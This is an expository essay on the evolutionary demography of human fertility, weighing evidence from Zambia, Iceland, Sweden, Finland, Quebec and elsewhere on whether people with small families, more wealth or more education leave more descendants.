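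Husbands and wives may also want different numbers of children. *Contraceptive Access and Fertility* (2014) describes a trial in Lusaka, Zambia, that gave women vouchers for immediate free access to long-acting contraceptives, either privately or with their husbands present. Contraceptive use rose, but births did not fall. Miller and Babiarz cite another analysis from Zambia, in which Nava Ashraf and colleagues found that, among couples who disagreed about having children, women given vouchers privately had 57% fewer unwanted births than women given them in front of their husbands. A couple's number of children can therefore be a compromise that matches neither partner's wishes.

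Access has a larger effect where people want small families. Romania banned abortion and family planning until 1989, and fertility fell by about 30% when the ban ended. Miller and Babiarz report an estimate that women who spent all their fertile years under the ban had about half a child, or 25%, more than they otherwise would have. This effect is substantial but small compared with a fall from six or seven births per woman to two. In the studies they reviewed that found a significant effect, family planning programmes explained 4% to 20% of the decline in fertility.

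These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have children only because they want sex. The women in Burkina Faso could get free contraception for three years, and most of them had a baby.

### Ideal, intended and achieved family size

In most rich countries, people say they would like about two children on average, but they have fewer. The European Union's total fertility rate of 1.38 is about 0.6 below two, though part of this gap is a tempo effect, meaning that the rate is temporarily lower because people are having children later.

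The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA, 2025) surveyed people in 14 countries, and one in five expected not to have the number of children they wanted. The sample was about 14,000 people, according to UNFPA's *Fertility fallacy*, and most of those who expected to miss their number expected fewer children or none. Economic barriers were the most common reason, named by 39% (UN News, 2025). UNFPA concludes that people are not rejecting parenthood but cannot have the families they want.

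The survey supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. If one person in five fell short by one child, removing every obstacle would raise the average by only 0.2 children, taking the European Union from 1.38 to about 1.6. The true shortfall could be larger in some countries, since the 14 surveyed ranged from South Korea to Nigeria, and young people may be too optimistic about their chances. Still, most people did not expect to miss the number they wanted. People who name money as the obstacle also mean different things by it. One couple might be unable to afford a second bedroom, while another could afford a third child if they gave up holidays.

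Much of the confusion about unmet desires comes from treating ideals and intentions as the same thing. An ideal family size is the number of children a person would choose if circumstances allowed. An intended family size is the number they plan to have, given their partner, age, health and income. Suppose a woman thinks three children ideal but intends to have two because her flat is small. She meets her partner at 34, has one child at 37 and by 40 has decided to stop. She has two fewer children than her ideal and one fewer than she first intended, but as many as she intends at 40. Researchers could count her as falling short or as having exactly what she planned, depending on what they asked and when.

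A person's ideal number of children can also be lower than the number of births they would choose. Pritchett gives the example of women who want three children but also want at least one boy. One in eight will have three girls and will need two more births on average to get a boy, which raises the average family from 3 children to 3.25. People who expect to lose a child may also aim for more births than their ideal. Some people don't have a number in mind. In Yemen, 30% of women answered that their number of children was "up to Allah".

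The number of children people have can fall even when the number they want stays the same. For example, 100 women might each want two children, or 200 in total. If infertility, separation or the lack of a partner prevented 50 of those births, and accidental pregnancies added 30 births they did not want, they would have 180 children, or 1.8 each. If better contraception then prevented all the accidental pregnancies, the average would drop to 1.5.

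In McPhillips, Wallace and Luhby (2026), *US fertility rate dropped to another record low in 2025*, the epidemiologist Alison Gemmill says that unintended pregnancy is less common in the United States than it used to be. Sigal Klipstein, a fertility doctor, says in the same article that the largest group of her patients who freeze their eggs want children but have not found the right partner. Contraception lets such women wait for a partner, and some of them will wait too long to have the children they want.

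### A desire for some children

The number of children people call ideal varies widely between societies. It averaged six in the Burkina Faso trial and eight in Cameroon in 1978, where women had fewer children than they called ideal. So the desire for two children is not universal, and poverty and lack of contraception are not the only reasons people have had more.

Even these large ideals need not come from a wish for as many descendants as possible. Dupas and colleagues cite research from West African countries where few people have savings or insurance, and where parents say that children give them economic security. Six children might also be close to the number that leaves the most surviving descendants there, so we cannot tell from the ideal alone which of the two motives parents have.

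The ideals of people in rich countries are more revealing, because nearly all children there survive and many couples could raise four or five. Very few people say they want as many as they could have. Their desire for children is separate from their desire for sex and often strong, but one or two children usually satisfy it. A fitness maximiser would want more, unless two children with every advantage leave more descendants than four with fewer advantages.

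## Can having fewer children leave more descendants in the long run?

Parents who have two children instead of four could end up with more grandchildren or great-grandchildren if having fewer siblings makes people better off and better-off people have more children. This is the best available defence of the claim that people in rich countries are fitness maximisers, because their low fertility would then be a way of leaving more descendants rather than a reproductive failure.

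According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, many early evolutionary studies of low fertility were theoretical attempts to find conditions under which having fewer children would lead to more descendants in the long run. A 2025 paper, *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, still describes parents in industrial countries as having fewer children to maximise those children's long-term reproductive success.

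### How many eggs should a bird lay?

The defence goes back to the ornithologist David Lack, who in the 1940s tried to explain how many eggs birds lay at one time. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016), biologists had thought that birds laid enough eggs to make up for the deaths in their species. Lack replied that selection acts on individuals. A bird that raises fewer young than it could will leave fewer descendants than neighbours that raise more, whatever happens to the species. But parents can find only so much food, and beyond some number each extra chick leaves the others hungrier. Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that, on average, gives them the most chicks they can feed.

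Parents that have more offspring can invest less in each, which is called the quantity-quality trade-off. Biologists test it by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If Lack was right, untouched broods should produce more surviving young than either enlarged or reduced ones. Some experiments found this, but in others the enlarged broods did best. Kestrels show one reason why birds might still lay fewer eggs. Parents given extra chicks raised more young that year, but they were less likely to live to breed again, so they had fewer over their lifetimes.

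Differences in parents' resources can hide a trade-off, as with Low's beetles. Moving chicks also avoids this problem, because an experimenter can give extra chicks to good and bad parents alike. Researchers can't do this with babies, so they have to compare families that differ in other ways too.

### When a smaller family wins

Suppose a couple has n surviving children, and each of these has f(n) surviving children on average. The couple's number of grandchildren is then

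n × f(n)

The trade-off means f(n) falls as n rises. Whether a small family leaves more descendants depends on how fast f(n) falls. The table compares a mild trade-off, f(n) = 2.2 − 0.1n, with a steep one, f(n) = 3 − 0.6n.

| Children (n) | Children each has, mild trade-off | Grandchildren | Children each has, steep trade-off | Grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
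| 3 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Under the steep trade-off, couples have the most grandchildren if they have two or three children, and having a fourth reduces that number by a third. Under the mild trade-off, couples with four children have many more grandchildren than couples with two, and the number of grandchildren keeps rising until n reaches 11. In general, if f(n) = a − bn, the best number of children is a/(2b).

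A third child adds f(3) grandchildren but lowers the number that each of the first two will have. Under the mild trade-off, the third child adds 1.9 grandchildren, while the first two together have 0.2 fewer. Under the steep one, the third child adds 1.2 and the first two together have 1.2 fewer, so the total number of grandchildren stays the same.

A parent who has two children instead of four will have more grandchildren only if each of the two has, on average, more than twice as many children as each of the four would have had. Evidence that children with many siblings do somewhat worse isn't enough to show this.

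### Two centuries of Icelandic families

Iceland's genealogical records show how far apart the two findings can be. Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, analysed 167,280 people born between 1700 and 1919, before Icelanders had modern contraceptives. Each additional sibling went with a lifespan about nine months shorter and with 0.07 fewer children. This is a real trade-off in Lack's sense. But multiplying Lynch's averages by the number of children in the family shows that it was far too mild to favour small families:

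| Children in the family | Average number of children each had | Grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 2.38 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 2.33 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 2.11 | 21.1 |

If each additional sibling reduced a person's number of children by 0.07, starting from 2.71 for an only child, parents would have the most grandchildren by having about 20 children.

Lynch had no data on wealth, so prosperous parents with many children may have hidden some of the disadvantage of having many siblings. Conversely, couples who lost a baby may have had another to replace it, which would make large families look less healthy than they were. Neither bias is likely to change the result. Parents of four would have had no more grandchildren than parents of two only if the four had averaged less than 1.3 children each, about half of what Lynch found.

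Other evidence from before the demographic transition is mostly consistent with this. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder report that short gaps between births endanger children, but that only one study had found that the women with the most births had fewer surviving children. They suggest several reasons: children on farms work from an early age, relatives help to raise them, and parents could not control many of the things that killed children.

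The trade-off is steeper where people inherit land or herds. Among East African herders, men with more brothers had fewer children because the brothers competed for the animals they needed to marry. In Ethiopia, Mhairi Gibson and Eshetu Gurmu found that men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children in families who inherited their land, but that siblings made little difference in families who got it from a government redistribution. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* also reports a trade-off among Finns of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

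Even so, parents with property to pass on did not usually keep their families small. Many had several children and left most of the property to one, which kept the estate whole and provided other heirs if that one died. A small family is therefore only one way to protect inherited wealth, and a fitness maximiser who chooses it gives up the descendants that more children could have left.

### Albuquerque and Uppsala

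Having fewer children might leave more descendants in modern economies, where schooling is expensive, jobs depend on it, and parents can spend almost without limit on a child's prospects. In 1995 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues published a test of this idea on men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) reports that in this and similar studies, children from smaller families got more education or wealth, but they were no more likely to survive and did not have more children themselves. A study of US military personnel and German physicians gave similar results. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) concluded that people in modern economies have fewer children, and produce and consume more wealth, than would maximise their fitness.

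The Albuquerque study included only men, did not use a random sample and did not follow families beyond the men's children. If wealth increases the number of descendants only in later generations, the study would have missed the effect.

Goodman and colleagues followed families for much longer. They began with 13,672 people, nearly everyone born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find their descendants up to the end of 2009. They also knew how many children the cohort's parents had and what work the head of the household did, so they could compare small and large founding families over three later generations. The table gives the simple averages. The two family-size columns include everyone, even those who died young or had no children.

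| Children in founding family | Children who entered university | Grandchildren who did | Great-grandchildren who did | Children per child | Children per grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 41.4% | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 3–4 | 12.9% | 36.9% | 40.7% | 1.68 | 1.84 |
| 5–6 | 9.9% | 33.7% | 40.8% | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 7 or more | 4.0% | 27.9% | 37.8% | 1.65 | 1.86 |

Small families gave their descendants a clear advantage in education. The advantage grew when the researchers adjusted for the parents' social position, the mother's age and other differences at birth. It lasted for three generations, though it shrank in each. But people from the smallest families had only as many children as people from the largest, and the grandchildren of the smallest families had slightly fewer than those of the largest. In the model, this means f(n) hardly changed with n, so parents with twice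 as many children had about twice as many grandchildren.

The researchers then repeated the test starting from the cohort members. They counted each person's grandchildren and great-grandchildren, and also estimated fitness in a way that allowed for descendants who had not finished having children. For each living descendant, they predicted the number of future births at Sweden's 2009 birth and death rates, then multiplied it by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. A grandchild expected to have 1.6 more children would add 0.25 × 1.6, or 0.4. They summed these values over all living descendants to get the person's estimated fitness.

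Estimated fitness rose in a straight line with the number of children a person had, even among the largest families, although the cohort averaged only 1.7 children. Goodman and colleagues found the same pattern among people whose parents had professional or office jobs. This group was a harder test of their conclusion because the educational benefits of a small family were greatest there.

As with the hyenas, counting offspring could miss a long-term gain from quality. Number of children had a correlation of 0.84 with estimated fitness, and number of grandchildren a correlation of 0.97. Number of grandchildren is the better guide in both species, but in Sweden either measure favours large families.

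Collins, in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, points out that people often confuse two trade-offs. In one, having more children lowers the children's social position, and in the other, it lowers the number of children they go on to have. The Swedish data show a strong trade-off of the first kind and no sign of the second.

The Swedish parents chose how many children to have, which weakens the study. Those who had four may have been unusually healthy or fond of children, and may have passed this on. Their children would then have had large families too, which could offset a real disadvantage of having more siblings. The study can't rule this out, but the disadvantage would have to be very large for parents of two to end up with more descendants than parents of four.

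### Could the payoff come later?

A defender of fitness maximising can reply that three or four generations are not enough. The Swedish figures show how much the descendants of a small family would have to make up. Using the averages for founding families of one or two and of three or four, a couple with two children could expect

2 × 1.65 × 1.78 ≈ 5.9 great-grandchildren

and a couple with four could expect

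4 × 1.68 × 1.84 ≈ 12.4 great-grandchildren

The larger family is ahead by a factor of 2.1. To catch up, the smaller family's later descendants would need to have more children per person than the larger family's. The next table shows how many more, assuming the larger family's descendants average 1.8 children each.

| Generations taken to catch up | Advantage needed in every generation | Children per person needed |
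|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 28% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 16% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 8% | 1.9 |

An advantage of 8% would have to last for about three centuries, and the Swedish data show no sign of such an advantage. After two generations, the smaller family's descendants were having 3% fewer children than the larger family's. Among the great-grandchildren, the gap in university entrance had shrunk to less than one percentage point.

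Cohort members with parents in the highest social group had 14% more children than those whose parents were unskilled workers, 1.85 against 1.62. The defence depends on this sort of effect, but it had disappeared by the next generation, when the figures were 1.80 and 1.84. An advantage that halved in every generation would have to start at about 42% to make up the shortfall, three times the advantage that the children of the highest group had.

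Later generations in the Swedish data also don't support the idea that having fewer children leaves more descendants, though they are harder to interpret. By 2009 the great-grandchildren of the smallest families had an average of 0.60 children and those of the largest had 0.78, but many were still young. Families of higher social position also had their children later, so fewer of their descendants had started having children. Collins notes that long generations are a disadvantage in a growing population, because lines with shorter generations reproduce more often. Goodman and colleagues add that long generations are an advantage in a shrinking population, because a line that doesn't replace itself dwindles sooner if its generations are short.

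Wealth might also matter mainly in a catastrophe that rich families survive and poor ones don't, in which case its benefit wouldn't show up in an ordinary century. But for the smaller family to come out ahead, a single catastrophe would have to kill more than half of the larger family's line and none of the smaller one's. Lynch cites estimates that the smallpox epidemic of 1707–1709 killed 26% of Icelanders and the Laki eruption of 1783 killed 25%. If the couple with four children lost a quarter of their 12.4 great-grandchildren and the couple with two lost none, the larger family would still be ahead by 9.3 to 5.9. Several such disasters, each falling almost entirely on the poorer line, could reverse the order. Existing records can't rule this out, but the possibility alone is not a good reason to think that small families leave more descendants.

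People who wanted as many descendants as possible would also have little reason to count on such a distant benefit. They could see the difference between having two children and having four within their own lifetimes, by counting their grandchildren.

### Do small families protect a line from dying out?

A more careful version of the defence is that small families are safer, even if they don't leave more descendants on average. Growth multiplies across generations, so a bad generation does lasting damage. A line that alternately doubles and falls to a quarter of its size has an average multiplier of 1.125, yet it halves every two generations and so does worse than a line that only replaces itself. If a few well-provided children are much less likely to fail than many poorly provided ones, a line with small families could outlast one with large families.

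But a larger family is itself insurance against having no grandchildren. In the Swedish cohort, about 27% of people had no children, counting those who died young, whether they came from families of one or two children or of three or four. If siblings' chances of childlessness were independent, a couple with two children would have a 7.3% chance of having no grandchildren (0.27²), and a couple with four a 0.5% chance (0.27⁴). For the smaller family to be as safe, each of its two children would need a 7.3% risk of childlessness instead of 27%. Siblings share many risks, so the true chances are higher for both couples, but four children are still safer than two. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder use this kind of insurance to explain why parents often have more children than they seem able to support.

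Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa (2012), in *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, measured the danger directly. They used church records and genealogies of 1,947 mothers from three Finnish parishes who had their first child between 1880 and 1979. They defined breeding failure as having no child who lived to 15. If each child survives with probability s, independently of the others, a mother of n children has a risk of

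(1 − s)^n

In the 1880s, 73% of children survived. If each child's survival were independent of the others', the risk of losing every child would be 27% for a mother of one, 7% for a mother of two and 2% for a mother of three. The actual risk was higher. Mothers needed about four children to reduce it to 5%, presumably because siblings caught the same diseases and lived through the same bad harvests.

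Mothers with smaller families ran a higher risk of breeding failure throughout the period, whereas the insurance argument depends on their risk being lower. Liu and colleagues also found no overall link between the number of children a mother had and her children's chances of surviving or of becoming parents. From the 1950s the risk of breeding failure was close to zero even for mothers of one child, so there was almost no risk left to insure against, at least in the first generation.

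The records do offer some support for a weaker kind of caution. As survival improved, Finnish mothers had fewer births, but about the same number of children who went on to become parents:

| Decade of first birth | Births per mother | Children surviving to 15 | Children who became parents, per mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880s | 5.3 | 73% | 2.0 |
| 1910s | 4.5 | 85% | 2.4 |
| 1930s | 3.2 | 93% | 1.9 |
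| 1950s | 2.4 | 99% | 2.0 |

The last column is less certain than the others because only a third of the mothers had complete records of which children became parents. It also leaves out women who never had a child. But it fits the first of Itao's two paths, on which falling births largely offset falling deaths. Finnish mothers of the 1950s had half as many babies as those of the 1880s, with little or no loss of reproductive success.

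Except in the very largest families, mothers who had more births also had more children who became parents, so most mothers could have had more descendants than they did. Liu and colleagues suggest that women are inclined to avoid ending up with no surviving child. The same pattern would appear if couples wanted two or three children who lived. Either goal requires many births when many children die, but only a few when nearly all survive. A fitness maximiser would have taken advantage of better survival to raise more children.

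## Do richer people have fewer children?

Wealth, like better survival, lets parents raise more children. A couple with twice the income can pay for more food, bedrooms and school fees. If people maximised their fitness, the rich would therefore have more children than the poor. They did in many farming and herding societies, but in the industrial societies of the twentieth century they usually had fewer.

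In *Social versus reproductive success*, the demographer Daniel Vining (1986) called this "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology". Sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection, assumed that individuals use favourable conditions to increase their share of the next generation's genes. Vining argued that people in modern cities plainly do not.

### From harems to *Who's Who*

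Rulers are the most extreme examples of the older pattern. According to *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?* (Kanazawa, 2003), Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, had at least 1,042 children. The true number is unknown because the people keeping count stopped recording daughters after a while and sons after 700.

Wealth also helped ordinary men have more children, though on a much smaller scale. East African herders needed animals to marry, so a man with a large herd could marry sooner or more often. Hackman and Hruschka (2020) review such studies in *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* and report that wealth often went with more children in small-scale societies, particularly for men. A rich man could marry several women and have more children than a rich woman could bear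 herself.

The older pattern was not universal. Hackman and Hruschka also cite many studies that found no link between wealth and number of children, or found that richer people had fewer, especially where people already worked for wages and sold goods in markets.

Vining found that the positive link held in modern cities only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Sociobiologists had often cited these generations as evidence for their view. In the generations before and after, richer and more successful people had fewer children. Kanazawa recounts that Vining also looked at men in Japan and the United States who were prominent enough for *Who's Who* or rich enough for the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. These men had no more children than the average for people born at the same time.

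In some data, the negative link between income and number of children is close to zero. Kanazawa compared the incomes and family sizes of 12,084 men in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and found a correlation of −0.02 after adjusting for age and marital status. Income therefore accounted for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in how many children the men had. But even a correlation of zero is hard to explain if people use their money to have as many descendants as they can.

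### Status and sex in Quebec

One answer is that successful men still do what once gave men more children, but that contraception now prevents the births. The anthropologist Daniel Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, tested this by asking men in Quebec about their sex lives as well as their children. He used their answers to estimate how many conceptions each man would have caused in a given period if nobody had used contraception:

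potential conceptions = [1 − (1 − p)^P₁] + [1 − (1 − p)^P₂] + … + [1 − (1 − p)^Pₙ]

Here n is the number of women a man slept with, P₁ is the number of times he had sex with the first of them, and p is the chance of conception each time. Each bracket is the chance that one woman conceives at least once. Suppose p is 3% and a man has sex 100 times in a year. He could expect 0.95 conceptions if he had one partner and 2.6 if he had sex ten times with each of ten partners. Extra partners add more conceptions than extra sex with the same partner because a woman who is already pregnant cannot conceive again.

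Men's status had no correlation with how many children they had (0.00), but it did correlate with their potential conceptions. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would have more children if not for contraception and monogamy.

The evidence for this is much weaker than Pérusse's summary suggests. He writes that status accounts for as much as 62% of the variation in potential conceptions. Yet Kanazawa gives the correlation for the whole sample as 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation, so the higher figure presumably comes from a small subgroup. Among unmarried men in their thirties, the correlation was 0.63. Some subgroups had only 8 or 14 men. Pérusse calls his sample representative, but according to Kanazawa it consisted of 433 acquaintances of students at two universities, all of them white and French-speaking.

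Kanazawa repeated the test with American survey data from 1988 to 1996. Among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes reported more sexual partners since the age of 18 and more frequent sex in the past year, after Kanazawa adjusted for age, race, religion and marital status. Among unmarried women, income made no difference to the number of recent partners. This sample is much better, but income still explained little, since all the factors together accounted for only 4% of the variation in men's lifetime number of partners. Men may also exaggerate their answers.

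Neither study can show how many children these men would have had without contraception, because people would then have behaved differently. A woman who sleeps with a man while on the pill might well refuse if she expected to become pregnant. The two studies do support the claim that men's success still brings them somewhat more sex. Kanazawa goes further and suggests that men's brains have difficulty comprehending modern contraception. But a man who buys condoms understands what they are for. If he wanted as many children as possible, he would look for partners who wanted them too.

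### Land, livestock and televisions

In poorer countries, part of the puzzle comes from how researchers measure wealth. Surveys there usually ask whether a household has things like a television, a car or concrete walls. A family that has these can afford more children, which might lead it to have more. But it probably also earns wages, lives near good jobs and expects schooling to pay off, all of which might lead it to have fewer.

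Suppose that farmers with little land have five children and farmers with a lot of land have six, while badly paid clerks have two and well-paid clerks have three. Within each occupation, richer people have more children. But if clerks are generally richer than farmers, a survey of the whole country will find that richer people have fewer. Hackman and Hruschka mention a study in Mongolia that found a similar pattern, in which wealthier people had fewer children overall but more children within both the urban and rural populations.

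They tried to separate the two effects using surveys of 562,324 women aged 40 to 50. They distinguished a household's economic capacity, meaning its ability to pay for children, from its market opportunities, meaning its chances of turning education into a good job. Neither can be observed directly, so they estimated both by assuming that land and livestock reflect only economic capacity, years of schooling reflect only market opportunities, and goods such as televisions reflect both. They also compared each woman with others in her neighbourhood or village, so that differences between regions would not distort the results.

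The table shows how many more or fewer children go with an increase of one standard deviation, which is roughly the gap between an average household and one that ranks above 84% of its neighbours.

| Women | More economic capacity | More market opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.13 | −0.53 |
| Urban | +0.17 | −0.76 |
| Rural | +0.17 | −0.39 |

Greater market opportunities were associated with fewer children in nearly all of the 151 surveys, while greater economic capacity was associated with more children in 87% of them. So people in these countries seem to have slightly more children when they can afford to.

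Even the small effect may not be due to wealth itself. The estimate of economic capacity depends mostly on land and livestock, and families that own these may want more children to work on the farm. The estimate of market opportunities depends mostly on schooling, which could change how many children women want as well as what jobs their children can get.

*Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2015) found a similar split within one small area. The study covered women in 21 villages and one town in rural Poland, where most families still did some farming but few lived on it alone. The women averaged 3.8 children, far above the Polish average. The last column compares the women who scored highest on each measure with those who scored lowest.

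| Measure | Difference in births per standard deviation | Highest compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Education of the woman and her parents | −7% | 35% fewer |
| Household's involvement in paid work | −5% | 24% fewer |
| Income, cars, computers and other non-farm wealth | +3% | 20% more |
| Land, cattle and machinery | +5% | 65% more |

These averages combine communities where women with more non-farm wealth had more children than their neighbours and communities where they had fewer. Non-farm wealth was also associated with more children among the least educated women, but with fewer among the most educated. Some of the link could run from children to wealth, because non-farm wealth includes the number of rooms in the house, and couples with many children may add rooms to fit them.

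### What an hour with a child costs

Economists have a different explanation, associated mainly with Gary Becker, for why the rich might have fewer children. Children take up their parents' time, and parents who earn more per hour lose more income for each hour they don't work. Suppose a child takes 5,000 hours that a parent would otherwise spend at work. A parent who earns $15 an hour gives up $75,000, while one who earns $60 an hour gives up $300,000. Economists call this lost income the opportunity cost of the child.

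This alone doesn't give high earners a reason to have fewer children, because the second parent also earns four times as much. The child costs both of them the same share of their income in lost work, and food and clothes cost the richer parent a smaller share. Higher pay makes each child more expensive but also leaves parents better able to afford one. Which effect is larger depends on further assumptions. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, names the two most important: parents can't easily pay someone else to do the caring, and they will readily have fewer children in exchange for leisure and other things they enjoy.

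The theory predicts that people with more money from sources other than their own work, such as an inheritance, will tend to have more children, even where people with high wages tend to have fewer. Such money makes children more affordable without increasing the pay a parent loses by spending an hour at home.

Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, found some evidence of this among Americans born between 1957 and 1964. They compared people's earnings and net worth (what they own minus what they owe) with how many surviving children they had by age 45 or later. White, black and Hispanic women with higher earnings had fewer children, but white women with higher net worth had more. White and Hispanic men with higher earnings had more children, which also fits the theory if their wives did most of the childcare. By contrast, black men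 with higher typical earnings had fewer children, though those with higher net worth had more.

The result for women's earnings is the hardest to interpret. Mothers often work less after a birth, so having children may have lowered their incomes, rather than income affecting how many children they had. The counts for men may be too low. Women in the survey reported 7% more surviving children than men did, probably in part because some men left out children from earlier relationships. If poorer men did this more often, richer men would appear to have more children relative to poorer men than they really did.

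Stulp and colleagues also compared actual family sizes with those they would expect if everyone had the same chance of having children and differed only by luck. Among white Americans, about twice as many people had exactly two children as luck would produce. Because so many people at every income stopped at two, there was rather little variation in family size for even large differences in wealth to explain.

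### High earners in Sweden

Swedish records avoid most of these problems. Kolk used tax and birth registers that cover everyone born in Sweden between 1940 and 1970, except those who emigrated or died early. The registers record the father of more than 99% of children. Kolk added up each person's income over their working life, so one year at home with a baby makes little difference to the total.

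Swedish men with higher incomes had more children in every generation. Men in the lowest income groups averaged fewer than 1.5 children, and those in the higher groups averaged well over two. At the very top, the average was about 3.5 for men born in 1940, but about 2.5 for those born in 1950 and 1960.

Among women, the link between income and number of children changed from negative to positive. Of those born in 1940, women with very low incomes had the most children, since many were housewives. Of those born in 1960, women with very low incomes had the fewest, and those slightly above the middle had the most. Part of this change arises because Kolk's measure of income includes child allowances and parental leave pay, which mothers received because they had children. When he counted only earnings from work, the link did not turn positive until women born in the 1970s, as he reports in *Income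 and fertility*, a short summary of the research. He cites similar findings on income and family life from Finland and the United States.

Much of the Swedish pattern comes from childlessness. Men without children had much lower incomes than fathers. Very large families were rare at any income, with fewer than 7% of people having four or more children. To take an invented example, if rich and poor fathers both averaged 2.4 children, but 35% of poor men and 12% of rich men had none, poor men would average 1.6 children and rich men 2.1 because of childlessness alone.

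Kanazawa found that American men with higher incomes were far more likely to marry, while women with higher incomes were somewhat less likely to. If poor men are childless because they can't find a partner, their childlessness doesn't show that they want children less than rich men do. Fatherhood could also raise men's incomes, if employers favour fathers or fathers work longer hours. And poor health could both lower a man's income and make him less likely to find a partner.

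Kolk suggests two reasons why the old negative link has faded in Sweden. Parents there can combine work and children more easily than in most countries, with parental leave that replaces 80–90% of most people's lost income. This lowers the opportunity cost of a child, especially for women. Differences in values between rich and poor may also have shrunk, so that both now want children but only some can afford them. Kolk speculates that richer people will have more children than poorer people in a growing number of countries, though he warns that Sweden may be a special case. Vining's exception is another reason for caution, because the link also turned positive in the mid-twentieth century and then became negative again.

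A positive link would not make Swedes fitness maximisers, because it shows only that richer people have more children than poorer people in the same country at the same time. Sweden is far richer than it was in 1800, but its people have far fewer children. The top earners born in 1960 averaged about 2.5 children, even though they could have afforded many more and people in Uppsala with more children had more descendants generations later.

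### The very rich

Billionaires are a better test, because money does not limit how many children they can have. The economist Ria Wilken found that the 948 wealthiest Americans had 2.99 children on average, according to the Taipei Times (2025). *Fatherhood in the U.S.* (Schweizer, 2019) reports that American adults generally have about two by the end of their childbearing years. The comparison is not quite fair, since most billionaires are men and many have married more than once. Still, it suggests that the very rich now have larger families than other Americans. Vining did not find larger families among the Forbes 400, but the family size of the very rich may have changed less than this suggests, because the average American family has become smaller since then.

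Three children is far fewer than a billionaire could afford. At $500,000 a year for 20 years, each child would cost $10 million. Three children would therefore take 3% of a $1 billion fortune, which could support 100 children without any further income.

A male billionaire is not biologically limited to three children either. The International Union for the Scientific Study of Population (IUSSP) notes that most men are probably able to father children several times a month from puberty until late in life. The limit is how many children their partners conceive and carry. A rich man could get around this by marrying several times, or by paying egg donors and surrogate mothers where the law allows it. Having more children need not harm the prospects of those he already has, since a billion dollars split ten ways leaves each child $100 million.

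His wife might still object to having more children, or leave him, and he could not give 30 children much of his time. But a man who cared above all about leaving descendants would accept these drawbacks, and very few billionaires do. Forbes looked at more than 700 American billionaires and found at least 22 with seven or more children, or about 3%, according to TBPN Digest's *Taylor Swift and Travis Kelce engaged* (2025).

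Elon Musk is the best known of these exceptions. His large family shows that at least one very rich man is willing to have many children, but it is little evidence about the other 97%. It also isn't clear that he wants to spread his own genes. He argues publicly that other people should have more children too, for the sake of humanity's survival. Since fitness is relative, a man who cared only about his own share of the next generation would have no reason to encourage everyone else.

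## Do more educated and more intelligent people have fewer children?

Intelligence would be at least as useful as money to someone trying to maximise their fitness. An intelligent person is better able to see that small families leave fewer great-grandchildren, look for a partner who wants many children, and plan a career that leaves room for them. So if intelligence led people to pursue fitness, more intelligent people should, other things equal, have more children.

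People who do well on intelligence tests usually spend longer in education, earn more and are healthier, and all of this can change how many children they have without changing how many they want. The size of the link between intelligence and number of children is therefore more informative than its direction. Most people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could, so if the most intelligent people were trying to maximise their reproductive fitness, we would expect them to have many more children than everyone else.

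The statisticians Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher all studied whether differences in family size would change a population's intelligence. Eugenicists misused data on these differences to argue for forced sterilisation.

### The selection differential

Biologists measure how strongly selection acts on a trait within one generation by the selection differential. If z is a person's value for the trait and w is their number of children, it is

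S = Cov(w, z) / mean(w)

The covariance is positive if people with more of the trait tend to have more children, and negative if they tend to have fewer. Suppose a population has only five women:

| Years of schooling (z) | Children (w) | (z − 14) × (w − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | −4 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 14 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 |
| 18 | 1 | −4 |

The women average 14 years of schooling and two children. The last column averages −1.6, which is the covariance, so S = −1.6/2 = −0.8 years. An easier way to get S is to average the mother's schooling over all the children, which gives 13.2 years, and subtract 14. The average over children is lower because it counts the least educated woman three times and the most educated only once.

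If every child got exactly as much schooling as its mother, average schooling would fall by 0.8 years in the next generation. But children also take after their fathers, and they inherit only some of whatever made their mothers stay in school. The genetic change is therefore much smaller than 0.8 years, and new schools can easily outweigh it.

### Test scores and family size

Most research on intelligence and family size is American. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, say it shows no clear link among people born in the first half of the twentieth century, and a small to moderate negative link among those born in the second half. The negative link is usually steeper for women. A minority of studies found that people with higher intelligence scores had more children.

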